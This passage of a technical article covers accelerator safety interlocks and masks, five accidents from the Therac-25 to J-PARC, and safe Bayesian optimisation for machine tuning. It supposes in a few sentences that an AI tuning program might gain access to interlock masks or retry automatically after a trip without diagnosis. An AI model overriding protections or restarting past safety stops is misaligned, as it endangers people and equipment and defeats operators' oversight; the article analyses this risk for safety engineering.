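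Schmidt asks for at least two independent ways to detect each failure, usually one that monitors the equipment and one that monitors the beam. This works well for failures that take many turns. Schmidt includes a wrong orbit or wrong focusing in the ring among these, and they are the errors that a tuning program is most likely to make. But in the lines that carry beam from one accelerator to the next, the beam passes only once, and Schmidt lists wrong magnet settings there among the failures that take one turn or less. A program that tunes such a line has much less protection than one that tunes a circulating beam, and its settings need checking before every shot.

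Software interlocks handle conditions that are too complicated to check with simple wiring. When CERN tested one on the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), the accelerator that feeds the LHC, the software had to renew its permit at regular intervals. If it crashed or stalled, the permit lapsed and the beam stopped. The controller treats this as a fifteenth permit in the AND rule, so the software can stop the beam but cannot keep it running when any of the other fourteen permits is missing.

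### Overriding routine control in ATLAS

The ATLAS detector's magnets store about 1.6 gigajoules, though the detector has no beam of its own to dump. A separate Detector Safety System can override the detector's routine controls. When it detects a hazardous condition on its list, it puts the equipment into a safe state chosen in advance.

Sakharov uses a cooling failure to explain how detector protection works. If the cooling stops, the electronics heat up, and a safety system can cut their power even if the accelerator is running normally and the control system has neither detected the problem nor authorised the shutdown. The safety system is separate because the control system may be the cause of the problem. If the same computers and network ran the detector and protected it, one fault could produce a dangerous command and also disable the response to it.

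The two systems exchange status information for diagnosis, so they are not completely isolated. Sakharov requires only that the protective action not depend on anything whose failure could plausibly have started the problem.

Sakharov also warns that a protected state can still have hazards. Cutting power or discharging a large magnet is itself a substantial physical process. The shutdown stops one dangerous sequence, but engineers still have to check that it does not start another.

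### Masks

Interlocks that suit a full-strength beam can prevent the machine from starting. During commissioning, some equipment may not be ready, and its missing permit would block even a beam too weak to harm anything. CERN therefore allows masks, each of which is a deliberate, temporary instruction to ignore one interlock input.

Operators can set masks remotely, but only on seven of the 14 inputs to each controller, and the hardware determines which seven. A mask also has no effect without a second signal, the setup beam flag. A separate system derives this flag from the beam's energy and the number of protons, and it is on only while the beam is too weak to damage equipment. For an input that operators can mask, the rule is:

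input accepted = permit present OR (mask set AND setup beam flag on)

Suppose operators mask an input, forget about it and start to accelerate the beam. When the beam becomes too powerful, the flag turns off and the part in brackets becomes false, so the input counts again even if nobody removes the mask. If the input's permit is still missing, the controller opens the loop and triggers a dump. If the flag's signal fails, the controller treats the beam as dangerous. A tuning program that gained access to the masks could suppress at most seven inputs per controller, and only with a weak beam.

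The limit for a weak beam falls steeply as energy rises. Sakharov gives the approximate relation:

maximum number of protons ∝ 1 ÷ energy^1.7

The energy rises by a factor of 15.6 from 450 GeV to 7 TeV, so the limit falls by a factor of about 106. Schmidt gives a damage level of 1 to 2 × 10¹² protons at 450 GeV. In a test at that energy, 8 × 10¹² protons clearly damaged a metal target and 2 × 10¹² did not. Dividing the damage level by 106 gives roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁰ protons at 7 TeV, which matches the range Schmidt lists. The agreement is reassuring but not independent proof, since both the relation and the 7 TeV figure come from simulations.

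For example, if the limit is 10¹² protons at 450 GeV, a beam of 10¹¹ protons, slightly less than one full bunch, is at a tenth of the limit at injection. The limit drops to 10¹¹ at about 1.7 TeV, roughly a quarter of full energy, so the masks would stop working there. CERN has changed the actual limits over the years.

The flag covers only damage, and a setup beam can still quench a magnet. The limit needs a safety margin because the calculation uses only energy and intensity, while damage also depends on the beam's width and where it strikes.

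A more serious weakness is that several protections use the same information. The beam loss monitors, for example, also use the beam energy to set their thresholds. If the system reported too low an energy, it could leave masks active and also set the monitors' thresholds too high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent protections. Sakharov notes that CERN now assesses the reliability of this information by tracing how an error would affect each system that receives it.

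The controllers' one other kind of exception is the jumper, a small metal link that engineers fit to an unconnected input so that the input always counts as permitted. Todd describes this as a very dangerous capability. Each of the two copies of the logic therefore has its own set of jumpers, and the controller will not start until their positions match a database. To move a jumper, someone has to go to the controller and take out the circuit board.

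### Raising intensity and reviewing each dump

Operators can also use weak beams to find faults, such as a wrong magnet setting or a valve blocking the pipe, before a stronger beam causes damage. Schmidt's procedure allows only a low-intensity beam into an empty LHC, and operators may inject a high-intensity one only once beam is circulating. A typical first bunch, called a pilot, has 5 × 10⁹ protons. This is at least 200 times below the damage level at injection, although it is enough to quench a magnet. A full batch from the SPS has about 3 × 10¹³ protons, at least 15 times the damage level.

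It takes twelve such batches to fill the ring, so each fill goes from harmless to dangerous. CERN planned the LHC's first months on the same principle, with protection increasing as the danger grew. Todd writes that the machine would run only at low intensity at first, while engineers were still installing the less critical parts of the protection system.

Engineers can also use a weak beam to test the protection under real conditions. CERN tested the monitors that detect changes in magnet current this way in a transfer line from the SPS, where one failed test with a full-strength beam could have wrecked the line. Engineers programmed a magnet's power supply to change its current just before the beam arrived. They then repeated the test with the change earlier and earlier, until it would have steered the beam off course. Every time, either the beam passed within its tolerances or the interlock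 blocked it. The monitor detected changes of less than 0.1%.

After a dump, somebody must rearm the system before the LHC can restart, even if the missing permit has returned. The controller that opened the loop holds it open, and the generator stops because its signal no longer comes back. According to Todd, rearming is required because experts should analyse every dump and confirm that the machine's protection is still intact.

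The controllers record each change of permit to the nearest microsecond, so the analysis can show which system acted first and whether the others followed. If two systems should have detected a fault and only one did, the dump still succeeded, but the machine has lost a layer of protection without any visible sign and might have no protection against the next fault of the same kind. Automatic tests before each run check for some of these hidden failures by exercising the permits and verifying that the loops respond in time.

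### Limits on transitions

Most of the limits so far apply to the state of the machine at one moment. Sakharov argues that this is not enough, because two safe states may have no safe route between them. A superconducting magnet, for example, may be safe at low current and safe at its operating current. The ramp from one to the other is acceptable only if the current rises in the right way and the cooling, quench protection and power interlocks all stay in order throughout. In Sakharov's terms, safe operation has two conditions:

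safe operation = every state along the way is safe AND the path itself is allowed

The second condition covers the speed of a change, the order of its steps and the interlocks that must be active during it. Sakharov presents this as a way of thinking and gives no method for calculating which paths are allowed, so engineers still have to work that out for each machine.

CERN builds some of these limits into the hardware. The LHC's beam permit is an input to the interlock that controls injection, and the injection permit is an input to the interlock that controls extraction from the SPS. Even when the SPS is ready, it therefore cannot send beam until the LHC can receive it. The setup beam flag similarly requires more protection when the beam goes from harmless to dangerous.

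Tuning programs need limits on transitions because they often jump from one trial setting to another. Suppose two steering magnets are set to +50 and −50 amperes, so their effects cancel and the beam stays on course. A program proposes −50 and +50, which also cancel. If the first magnet changes before the second, both are briefly at −50 amperes and push the beam the same way. Checking only the old and new settings would miss this problem. To prevent it, the control software must change both magnets' currents together or keep the beam off until both have reached their new values.

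## Accidents and what they revealed about protection

In 1986, two patients at a cancer clinic in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses from a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine because two of its settings failed to change together. The Therac-25 was a small electron accelerator made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from only eleven installed machines.

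### The Therac-25

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times the current of electron treatment. A filter then spread the X-rays evenly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The high-current beam could kill a patient if the target and filter were not in its path, so the beam settings had to match the turntable's position. Manufacturers traditionally enforced this with electromechanical interlocks, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

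Most treatments used X-rays, so the Tyler operator sometimes typed "x" out of habit when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake quickly, and the software then went wrong in four steps:

1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete. It began to set up the beam for X-rays, which took about eight seconds because several magnets had to change.
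2. Within those eight seconds, she moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
3. One part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part, which set the beam, checked for edits only while the first magnet was changing, so it kept the X-ray settings.
4. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready". No part of the software compared the beam settings with the turntable.

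The first Tyler patient should have received 1.8 gray. According to later simulations, he received 165 to 250 gray in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The chambers that measured the dose could not register that much radiation, and the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. The second patient died three weeks after a similar overdose in April.

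Pressing "P" to proceed was a reasonable habit because the Therac-25 stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days, and the software allowed up to five retries before it required a full reset. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator used all five retries on one patient while the display read "no dose" each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 130 to 170 gray.

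In 1983, AECL had analysed the machine's safety using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis left out programming errors. It gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without explaining where the number came from. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It told hospitals that its repair had made the system at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and the Canadian regulator asked for an independent sensor to check the turntable's position, but AECL had not installed one when the Tyler patients were treated.

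Correcting the Tyler fault alone would not have prevented the accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, when a different software error gave a patient an estimated 80 to 100 gray instead of 0.86. The software repeated its setup test hundreds of times, adding one to a counter on each pass, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for a positioning light.

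The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not keep the machine safe, and had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment until August 1987. AECL corrected both errors. More importantly, it added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold. The old system had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit worked independently of the software and measured the radiation itself, so it could stop an overdose even if nobody had discovered the cause. AECL also added the turntable sensor, with a hardware interlock.

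### The same fault in the Therac-20

The Therac-20, an earlier machine, was built around an accelerator that could run without a computer. It kept its mechanical interlocks and had separate circuits to monitor how the electron beam was spread. AECL later reused some of its software in the Therac-25.

After the Tyler deaths, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. The machine's fuses and circuit breakers had been tripping ever since the centre acquired it. This could happen three times a week when a new class of students started and then not again for months. Borger found that the students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. Leveson and Turner report that the cause was the same software error as at Tyler, but the Therac-20's protective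 circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 come close to a natural experiment on hardware interlocks. Operators triggered the same software fault on both machines, and the result was a blown fuse on the Therac-20 and a fatal overdose on the Therac-25. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Therac-25 also had a higher energy and a new accelerator design, and there is no evidence about whether the Therac-20 had the Yakima error. A low injury count would prove little, because hospitals reported few accidents at the time. The stronger evidence is that Borger could produce the fault on purpose and see the hardware stop it.

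The hardware also masked the fault. For years, a dangerous error in the code blew fuses, and people replaced them without finding out why. If anyone had traced the cause earlier, AECL might have corrected the code before using it in a machine without the same protection.

The students are a useful model for an AI that explores settings because they exposed the fault by doing things that experienced operators rarely did. A tuning program may do such things far more often. Yet Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, finds that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

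### The Tevatron: monitors switched off to save beam time

The Tevatron at Fermilab collided protons with antiprotons, their antimatter counterparts. On 5 December 2003, operators withdrew a set of Roman pots, small detectors that move to within millimetres of the beam. One pot then moved back in on its own. Fermilab's *Accelerator Update* for that day records a quench at 10:36 a.m. that affected 16 of the ring's 24 refrigeration sections.

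The pot's motor control was faulty. *Beam-Induced Damage to the Tevatron Components*, by Mokhov, Czarapata and colleagues, explains that the brakes stayed off as long as the controller kept sending drive pulses, even after the pot had reached its limit switch. The pot had no physical stop.

The pot stopped 5 millimetres from the centre of the pipe and sprayed particles downstream, which quenched five bending magnets. A bypass circuit began to divert current around them, as designed. Their field weakened as the current fell, so the remaining beam drifted sideways by about 0.005 millimetres per turn. After about 300 turns, or 6.3 milliseconds, its edge reached a collimator. The beam bored through 5 millimetres of tungsten and then cut a groove about 25 centimetres long in a steel collimator further on. Repairs took ten days.

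The quench detectors took a reading every 16 milliseconds, and this quench began just after a reading. They signalled for a beam dump several milliseconds after the beam was gone. By Sakharov's measure, the timing ratio was about 16 ÷ 6.3 = 2.5, so the detectors could not reliably prevent the damage.

The beam loss monitors could probably have acted in time, since their processors checked for losses every 2 milliseconds, but operators had disabled their ability to dump the beam whenever there were antiprotons in the ring. Annala explains in *Issues and Experience with Controlling Beam Loss at the Tevatron Collider* that Fermilab had designed the monitors in the early 1980s, when the accelerator started a new cycle every 57 seconds and a false trip wasted less than a minute. As a collider, the Tevatron needed up to 24 hours to collect enough antiprotons for the next run. Recovery from a quench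 took only about two hours, and experience had shown that the magnets could survive one. The monitors often failed or lost their settings, so leaving them active risked losing the antiprotons to a false trip.

This was a sensible trade if a quench was the worst that could happen. Even with the accident included, the masks may have saved beam time overall if they prevented more than ten false trips for every accident of this kind, because ten days of repairs took as long as ten false trips at 24 hours each. Fermilab still had good reason to change the policy, because the next accident might have done more damage, and better monitors could reduce the time lost to both accidents and false trips.

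By July 2004, the quench detectors could trigger a dump within about 2 milliseconds, which lowers the timing ratio to 0.3. Fermilab installed physical stops for the pots and rewired their brakes. It also began replacing the loss monitors with a system with separate thresholds for injection, acceleration and collisions, and for fast and slow losses. Annala adds that when engineers reviewed earlier quenches, they found several with the same features, most caused by electrical sparks. Nobody had previously recognised these as a separate kind of failure.

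Engineers checking the rest of the system also found that the masks could restart in an arbitrary state after a power failure, although the design required every mask to be off. An operator could therefore have believed a protection was active when it was not.

### The SPS: a false trip that caused the damage

On 25 October 2004, CERN was testing the extraction of a full LHC batch from the SPS. The batch had 3.4 × 10¹³ protons at 450 GeV and carried about 2.5 megajoules of energy. A septum magnet had to bend it into the transfer line at exactly the right angle.

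During the 2004 high-intensity extraction test at the SPS, the septum magnet kept switching off. In *Transfer Line Damage During High Intensity Proton Beam Extraction from the SPS*, Goddard traces the problem to temperature sensors on the magnet, which picked up electrical noise from the beam. The magnet's controller registered the noise as overheating and cut the power. Staff masked the temperature inputs, but the noise travelled along the cables and set off other inputs to the same controller. The trouble lasted several hours, according to Goddard, Kain and colleagues in *TT40 Damage during 2004 High Intensity SPS Extraction*. The test was running late, so staff kept extracting high-intensity beam while they looked for the cause.

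In the last extraction, the power supply tripped 13 milliseconds before the beam arrived. The current then fell as follows, according to the beam-line records and a simulation:

| Time before extraction | Error in the septum current | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ms | 0% | The power supply tripped |
| 7 ms | −0.5% | A software check found the current within tolerance |
| 3 ms | −2.5% | The logging system recorded the current |
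| 0 ms | About −6% | The beam left the SPS at the wrong angle |

The beam hit the pipe inside a focusing magnet and cut a slit 25 centimetres long. It also removed metal along 110 centimetres of the pipe's inner surface and left drops of steel on the opposite wall. CERN had to replace the magnet, and the people who replaced it received some radiation (Wenninger, 2004, *TT40 Incident*).

The controller had carried out its two protective actions in the wrong order, switching off the magnet before it blocked extraction. Switching off a septum is harmless when no beam is coming, but very dangerous a few milliseconds before extraction. The false trip directly caused damage, not just the lost time people usually expect, because nobody had made sure that the magnet's safe state was also safe for the beam.

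CERN changed the order to block the beam about 10 milliseconds before cutting the power. It moved the software check to 2 milliseconds before extraction and disconnected the temperature sensors. It adopted a new monitor that could react within 0.1 milliseconds to a 0.1% change in the septum current. CERN also introduced the LHC's rules for masks in the SPS to prevent staff from bypassing interlocks when the beam was dangerous.

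Goddard also recommends solving each problem before raising the intensity, and putting machine protection ahead of efficiency during such tests. Goddard expected this to be the hardest change to enforce because it was cultural. The SPS already had a working prototype of the new interlock system on the day of the accident.

### The LHC: more helium than the worst case

The LHC accident of 19 September 2008 happened with no beam in the machine. Engineers were testing the magnets at high current when a connection between two of them failed. An electric arc formed across the gap, and the damage released several tonnes of helium.

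CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) describes what followed. The magnets sit inside an insulating vacuum vessel, which has relief valves in case helium leaks into it, but the valves were too small for this leak. Pressure built up and pushed so hard along the vessel's length that the magnets' supports gave way and magnets moved, causing further damage. CERN had to remove 53 magnets from the tunnel. Soot from the arc had contaminated the beam pipes, and scraps of insulation had spread far beyond the damaged area.

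The valves worked as designed, but Sakharov notes that the real flow of helium was substantially larger than in the maximum credible incident defined by an earlier risk analysis. CERN's revised design would eventually enlarge the total opening of the valves 40-fold, enough for twice the flow of 2008. The new limit is much better, but it is still an estimate of the worst case.

CERN could not establish exactly what was wrong with the connection because the arc had destroyed it. Engineers made similar defects in the laboratory by departing badly from the proper assembly procedure. They also developed more sensitive tests and used them to find two joints with abnormally high resistance inside magnets elsewhere in the ring. Both joints had already passed tests at full current, which shows that a component can meet every requirement and still have a defect that matters later.

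CERN designed a system to detect such defects during operation by monitoring the resistance of the high-current connections all around the ring. It needed about 2,000 additional crates of electronics and 160 kilometres of cable.

### J-PARC: a restart after 13 minutes

The Hadron Experimental Facility at J-PARC, an accelerator complex in Tokai, Japan, fires protons at a gold target to produce other particles. Normally, the accelerator releases 3 × 10¹³ protons evenly over two seconds. At 11:55 a.m. on 23 May 2013, it released 2 × 10¹³ protons in 5 milliseconds, as *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC* (2014) reports.

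The target received a third fewer protons than usual, but about 270 times as fast:

(2 × 10¹³ ÷ 0.005 s) ÷ (3 × 10¹³ ÷ 2 s) ≈ 267

The protons hit the gold target at J-PARC too quickly for it to cool, and part of it was damaged. A hard limit on the number of protons per cycle would not have stopped this beam. *Malfunction, Cause and Recurrence Prevention Measures of J-PARC Slow Extraction*, by Tomizawa, Kimura and colleagues, traced the fault to the power supply of a magnet that adjusts the flow of protons through feedback. The dangerous command came from equipment meant to improve the beam, which is also what a tuning program is meant to do.

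An alarm went off during an experiment at J-PARC, and the experiment stopped. According to The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013), the researcher in charge decided there was no danger and restarted the equipment 13 minutes later. But the target's container was not airtight, and radioactive material was leaking into the beamline room. The material then spread to the hall where people were working, and exhaust fans carried some of it outside.

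Japan Press Weekly's *33 people exposed to radiation at nuclear laboratory* (2013) gives the highest individual dose as 1.7 millisieverts, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. It also reports that the laboratory had never assessed the possibility of a leak. This helps to explain the restart, because the staff had no scenario with which to interpret the alarm. It is unclear how much the second run added to the release.

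J-PARC informed the authorities at about 9:30 p.m. the next day. *Tests continued for 37 hours after radiation leak at neighboring lab* describes how a neighbouring laboratory that shared the same accelerators kept its beam on for another three hours, until 37 hours after the leak began. J-PARC's manual called for beams to stop after a serious accident, but senior staff were busy with the aftermath and slow to give the order.

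Planned improvements to the hall included bulkheads, air filters and an exhaust stack. These contain a release instead of preventing one, so they would also help against a fault nobody had predicted. J-PARC (2015) reported that the facility reopened to users on 24 April 2015, 23 months after the accident.

### Sorting the causes

Five accidents are a small and biased sample. People ran all of these machines without AI, and laboratories rarely report accidents that their protection prevented. The blown fuses in Chicago became known only because Borger looked for their cause. Even injuries often went unreported. When the Therac-25 overdoses began, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report them, and a government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The cases are therefore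 good evidence of how protection can fail, but little evidence of how often it does.

Sorting them also takes some judgement, and most have more than one cause.

| Cause | Therac-25 | Tevatron | SPS | LHC | J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard missing from the analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Event faster than detection | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Restart without diagnosis | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
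| Protection masked | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Software as sole barrier | Largely | No | No | No | No |

The first row partly reflects hindsight, since a hazard that engineers had fully analysed would be less likely to cause an accident worth publishing. Still, it suggests that hardware alone is not enough. Four of the five machines had substantial hardware protection, which failed because its designers had expected a different event. A learned constraint would probably have had the same gap, because data from normal operation contained no examples of these failures. The best defence against an unforeseen cause was protection that acted on the harmful effect, such as the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit or the LHC's larger relief valves.

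Speeding up detection was easier than learning that such a fast event was possible. Once engineers knew, they made the Tevatron's quench detectors about eight times faster within months, partly because newer processors were already in place and needed only an added function.

False trips led people to mask sensors and restart machines carelessly. Fermilab disabled monitors that stopped the beam too often, CERN's staff masked sensors that indicated overheating in a cool magnet, and the Therac-25's operators learned that nearly every stop was harmless. In each case, people had good evidence that most trips were false and too little reason to suspect that one of them was real. Fewer false trips therefore make a machine safer as well as more productive.

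Of the five machines, only the Therac-25 relied mainly on software for protection, and it was the only one to kill anyone. It was also the only one that aimed its beam at people, so the deaths alone do not prove that software is the worst barrier. The Therac-20 provides stronger evidence because it had the same faulty code but also a protective circuit that the code could not override.

Restarting without a diagnosis was dangerous because stopping had not fixed the original fault. At Tyler, pressing a key a second time delivered another overdose. At the SPS, the magnet could switch off at the wrong moment on any new attempt, and after several hours it did. An AI agent that retries automatically could make the same number of attempts much faster than an operator, who needs at least a few seconds for each one.

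## Bayesian optimisation with learned safety limits

Every interlock trip wastes beam time and gives people another reason to mask a sensor, so it helps if a tuning program can predict which settings would cause one. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation models only the quantity it is trying to improve and will test any setting that looks promising. Safe Bayesian optimisation also models the signals that could stop the machine, and it avoids settings where one of them might exceed its limit.

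### Predictions with a margin

The usual model is a Gaussian process. For any setting, it gives a mean, which is its best prediction, and a standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings produce similar results. A function called the kernel specifies how similar the results should be for any two settings, and its lengthscale is roughly the distance over which one measurement affects predictions at other settings.

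The algorithm fits one model to the objective, such as total beam loss, and another to each safety signal, such as the reading of a single beam loss monitor. It tries a setting only if every safety signal meets this condition:

mean + β × standard deviation ≤ limit

Engineers choose β, and a higher value makes the program more cautious. Suppose a loss monitor has a limit of 30 nanoamperes (nA), and the model predicts 20 nA for a setting, with a standard deviation of 3 nA. With β = 2, the pessimistic prediction is 20 + 2 × 3 = 26 nA, so the program may try the setting. With β = 4, the prediction is 32 nA, so the program must choose a different setting.

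### Growing the safe region

The program needs at least one setting that engineers already know is safe, usually the machine's current setting. It treats everything else as unsafe until data suggest otherwise. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues do this in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) by scaling the signals so that, without data, the pessimistic prediction is always above the limit.

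A simple version shows how the region grows. Let the model start with a mean of 30 nA, equal to the limit, and a standard deviation of 30 nA. The program then measures 20 nA at the safe start. For a common kernel, and ignoring measurement noise, the prediction at a distance d from the start is:

k = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

mean = 30 − 10k

standard deviation = 30 × √(1 − k²)

Here ℓ is the lengthscale. If ℓ is 20% of a magnet's allowed range, the predicted loss at a setting 2% of the range from the start has a mean of about 20 nA and a standard deviation of 3 nA, as in the example above. With β = 2, the condition holds up to 3.3% of the range from the start. When the program measures a low loss near the edge of this region, the uncertainty there shrinks and the edge moves outwards.

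SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, chooses between safe settings that might beat the best result so far and safe settings that might enlarge the safe region. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains that SafeOpt tries the one with the most uncertain result. This makes learning efficient, but it also means that SafeOpt often tests settings close to the edge of the estimated safe region. It cannot cross a band of unsafe settings, so it may never find a better setting on the other side.

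### The risk over a whole run

If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a setting exactly at the edge with β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. That may sound acceptable for one step. For 200 independent steps at the edge, the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The program would exceed the limit between four and five times on average. Real runs should exceed it less often, because many steps are well inside the safe region and errors at neighbouring settings are correlated. But a machine with many safety signals has more ways to violate a limit at each step.

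The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk among the steps. To keep the total below 1% over 200 steps, each step may have a risk of only 0.005%, which requires a β of about 3.9. The pessimistic prediction in the example then becomes 31.7 nA, so the program must reject a setting that passed easily with β = 2. Dividing the 1% among 224 signals as well raises β to about 5.

The theory behind SafeOpt instead uses a bound that holds for all settings and all steps at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version that a program can compute as it runs:

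β = B + (R ÷ √λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K ÷ λ) ÷ δ))

- δ is the acceptable probability that the bound fails anywhere during the whole run.
- R describes the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes.
- K is a table of kernel values for every pair of settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, grows as the program collects data, so β grows too.
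- B is an upper limit on the complexity of the true function, as measured by a quantity called its norm. Functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests have a larger norm.

With δ = 0.01, the 1% limit on the probability of a safety violation covers the entire run, however long it lasts. If there are several safety signals, engineers have to divide δ among them. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) instead states its safety theorem per iteration, and anyone relying on such a guarantee should check what it implies for a full run.

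The formula is valid only if its assumptions hold. The chosen kernel must be able to describe the true function, and the experimenters must know a valid value for B. The noise must average to zero and rarely produce large spikes. The function must also stay the same throughout the run, so that a setting that was safe earlier remains safe.

The value of B is the hardest to justify. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive it from what they normally know about a machine. In practice, most programs set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead of using the formula. Fiedler and colleagues tested this shortcut in simulation, with the right kernel and well-behaved noise, by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with β = 2. SafeOpt evaluated at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those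 runs. The function's norm was 10, so the formula would have given a β larger than 10.

Their alternative replaces B with a limit on how fast the signal can change, called a Lipschitz bound, and a limit on the size of the noise. A setting is safe if:

measured value + largest noise error + (fastest change × distance) ≤ limit

If the loss limit is 30 nA, a monitor reads 20 nA, the noise never exceeds 2 nA and the loss never rises by more than 4 nA per ampere, the program may move the magnet current by up to (30 − 20 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2 amperes. The program still uses the Gaussian process to choose the safe setting that looks most useful, but a bad kernel can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe. The guarantee now depends on the noise bound and the maximum rate of rise, which an engineer can at least discuss in physical terms.

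### The experiments at HIPA and SwissFEL

Kirschner and colleagues tested safe Bayesian optimisation on HIPA and SwissFEL, two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute. HIPA is a proton accelerator with an average beam power of 1.3 megawatts. Haj Tahar and colleagues later trained their policy on its injector. SwissFEL is an X-ray laser that runs on an electron accelerator.

At HIPA, the program adjusted up to 16 focusing magnets to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. It also had to stay within 224 limits, mostly on collimator currents, collimator temperatures and loss monitors. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock threshold, the program used the warning level as the limit.

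Searching all 16 dimensions at once would take too much computation. The program therefore made small changes around its best setting to find a promising direction, then searched along that line. The main version limited each step from the current best setting to 10% of the allowed range. This kept a bad prediction from moving the machine to a distant setting. It also saved time, because the feedback systems that steady the beam settle faster after small changes; a version without the limit took about 1.5 times as long.

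The team compared these programs with three methods that had no model of the safety limits: ordinary Bayesian optimisation, Nelder–Mead (a classic search method) and CMA-ES (an evolutionary algorithm).

| Beam current and magnets | Method | Learned limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µA, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | No | Interlock at step 12 |
| 100 µA, 5 magnets | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | No | Interlock at step 19 |
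| 100 µA, 5 magnets | CMA-ES | No | Exceeded a limit at step 12, but no interlock |
| 100 µA, 5 magnets | Safe Bayesian optimisation | Yes | No interlock |
| 1,930 µA, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | No | Interlock, stopped after 50 steps |
| 1,930 µA, 16 magnets | Safe Bayesian optimisation, one magnet at a time | Yes | Interlock, stopped after 110 steps |
| 1,930 µA, 16 magnets | Safe Bayesian optimisation, best direction | Yes | No interlock in two runs |

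The low-current comparison favours the learned limits, although there were few runs. At full current, one of the three runs with learned limits still triggered an interlock. Those runs used an earlier configuration, which had no safety margin and used a single model for whichever of the 224 signals was closest to its limit. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this combined signal was not smooth enough for the model, or that a noisy monitor was already near its limit.

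For the low-current tests, they recommended and used a margin of 10% below each limit. They needed some margin because they had set β to 1. Under a normal distribution, a setting that only just passes the safety check then has a 16% chance of exceeding the boundary the program uses. With the 10% margin and the warning levels, the program's predictions could be somewhat wrong without stopping the beam.

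HIPA's hardware interlocks stayed active throughout, so the experiments showed how often a program triggered them but did not test whether it could replace them. The interlocks also affected what the program could learn, because they stopped the beam before the control system had recorded the measurement that exceeded its limit. As a result, nobody knows how far the signals went over their limits. A program that resumes after a trip without any record of the failure could try a nearby setting next.

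The SwissFEL experiment is weaker evidence about safety. The program adjusted target positions for the beam under a single limit that combined readings from 16 loss monitors, but the monitors detected no losses. The experiment did confirm that small steps are useful, because the version without a step limit often caused the laser's pulse energy to drop, which would disturb anyone using the beam.

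### Later tests

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, distributes precise timing along 3.4 kilometres through a chain of lasers and optical links. Each laser and link has a controller whose gains (how strongly it reacts to errors) need tuning, and bad gains can make the system unstable. *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System at European XFEL* (Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues, 2023) uses timing jitter as both the objective and the safety signal, because jitter rises steeply as the system approaches instability.

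Their algorithm first explores the edge of the safe region with cautious, fixed model parameters. It then freezes the region, refits the model and looks for the best setting inside it. In a simulation with ten gains, it found the optimum after 296 trials, compared with 671 for SafeOpt. The much smaller hardware test used one laser and one link in a laboratory. The safety proof assumes that the pessimistic prediction is never below the true value, which Lübsen and colleagues acknowledge requires advance knowledge of the system. They report speed and jitter but not the number of safety violations. By 2025, according to *Sub-FS Reference Timing* (2025), the work had moved to a 7-kilometre round trip with eight gains, where manual tuning had reached a jitter of about 1.5 femtoseconds.

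*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) counts violations, but only in simulation. It compares a version of SafeOpt with the Lipschitz approach for tuning one, two and three parameters of a car's controller, with 100 runs per experiment. Neither method violated a limit, but zero violations in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% of runs. The paper also warns that SafeOpt's result depends on the kernel and its parameters.

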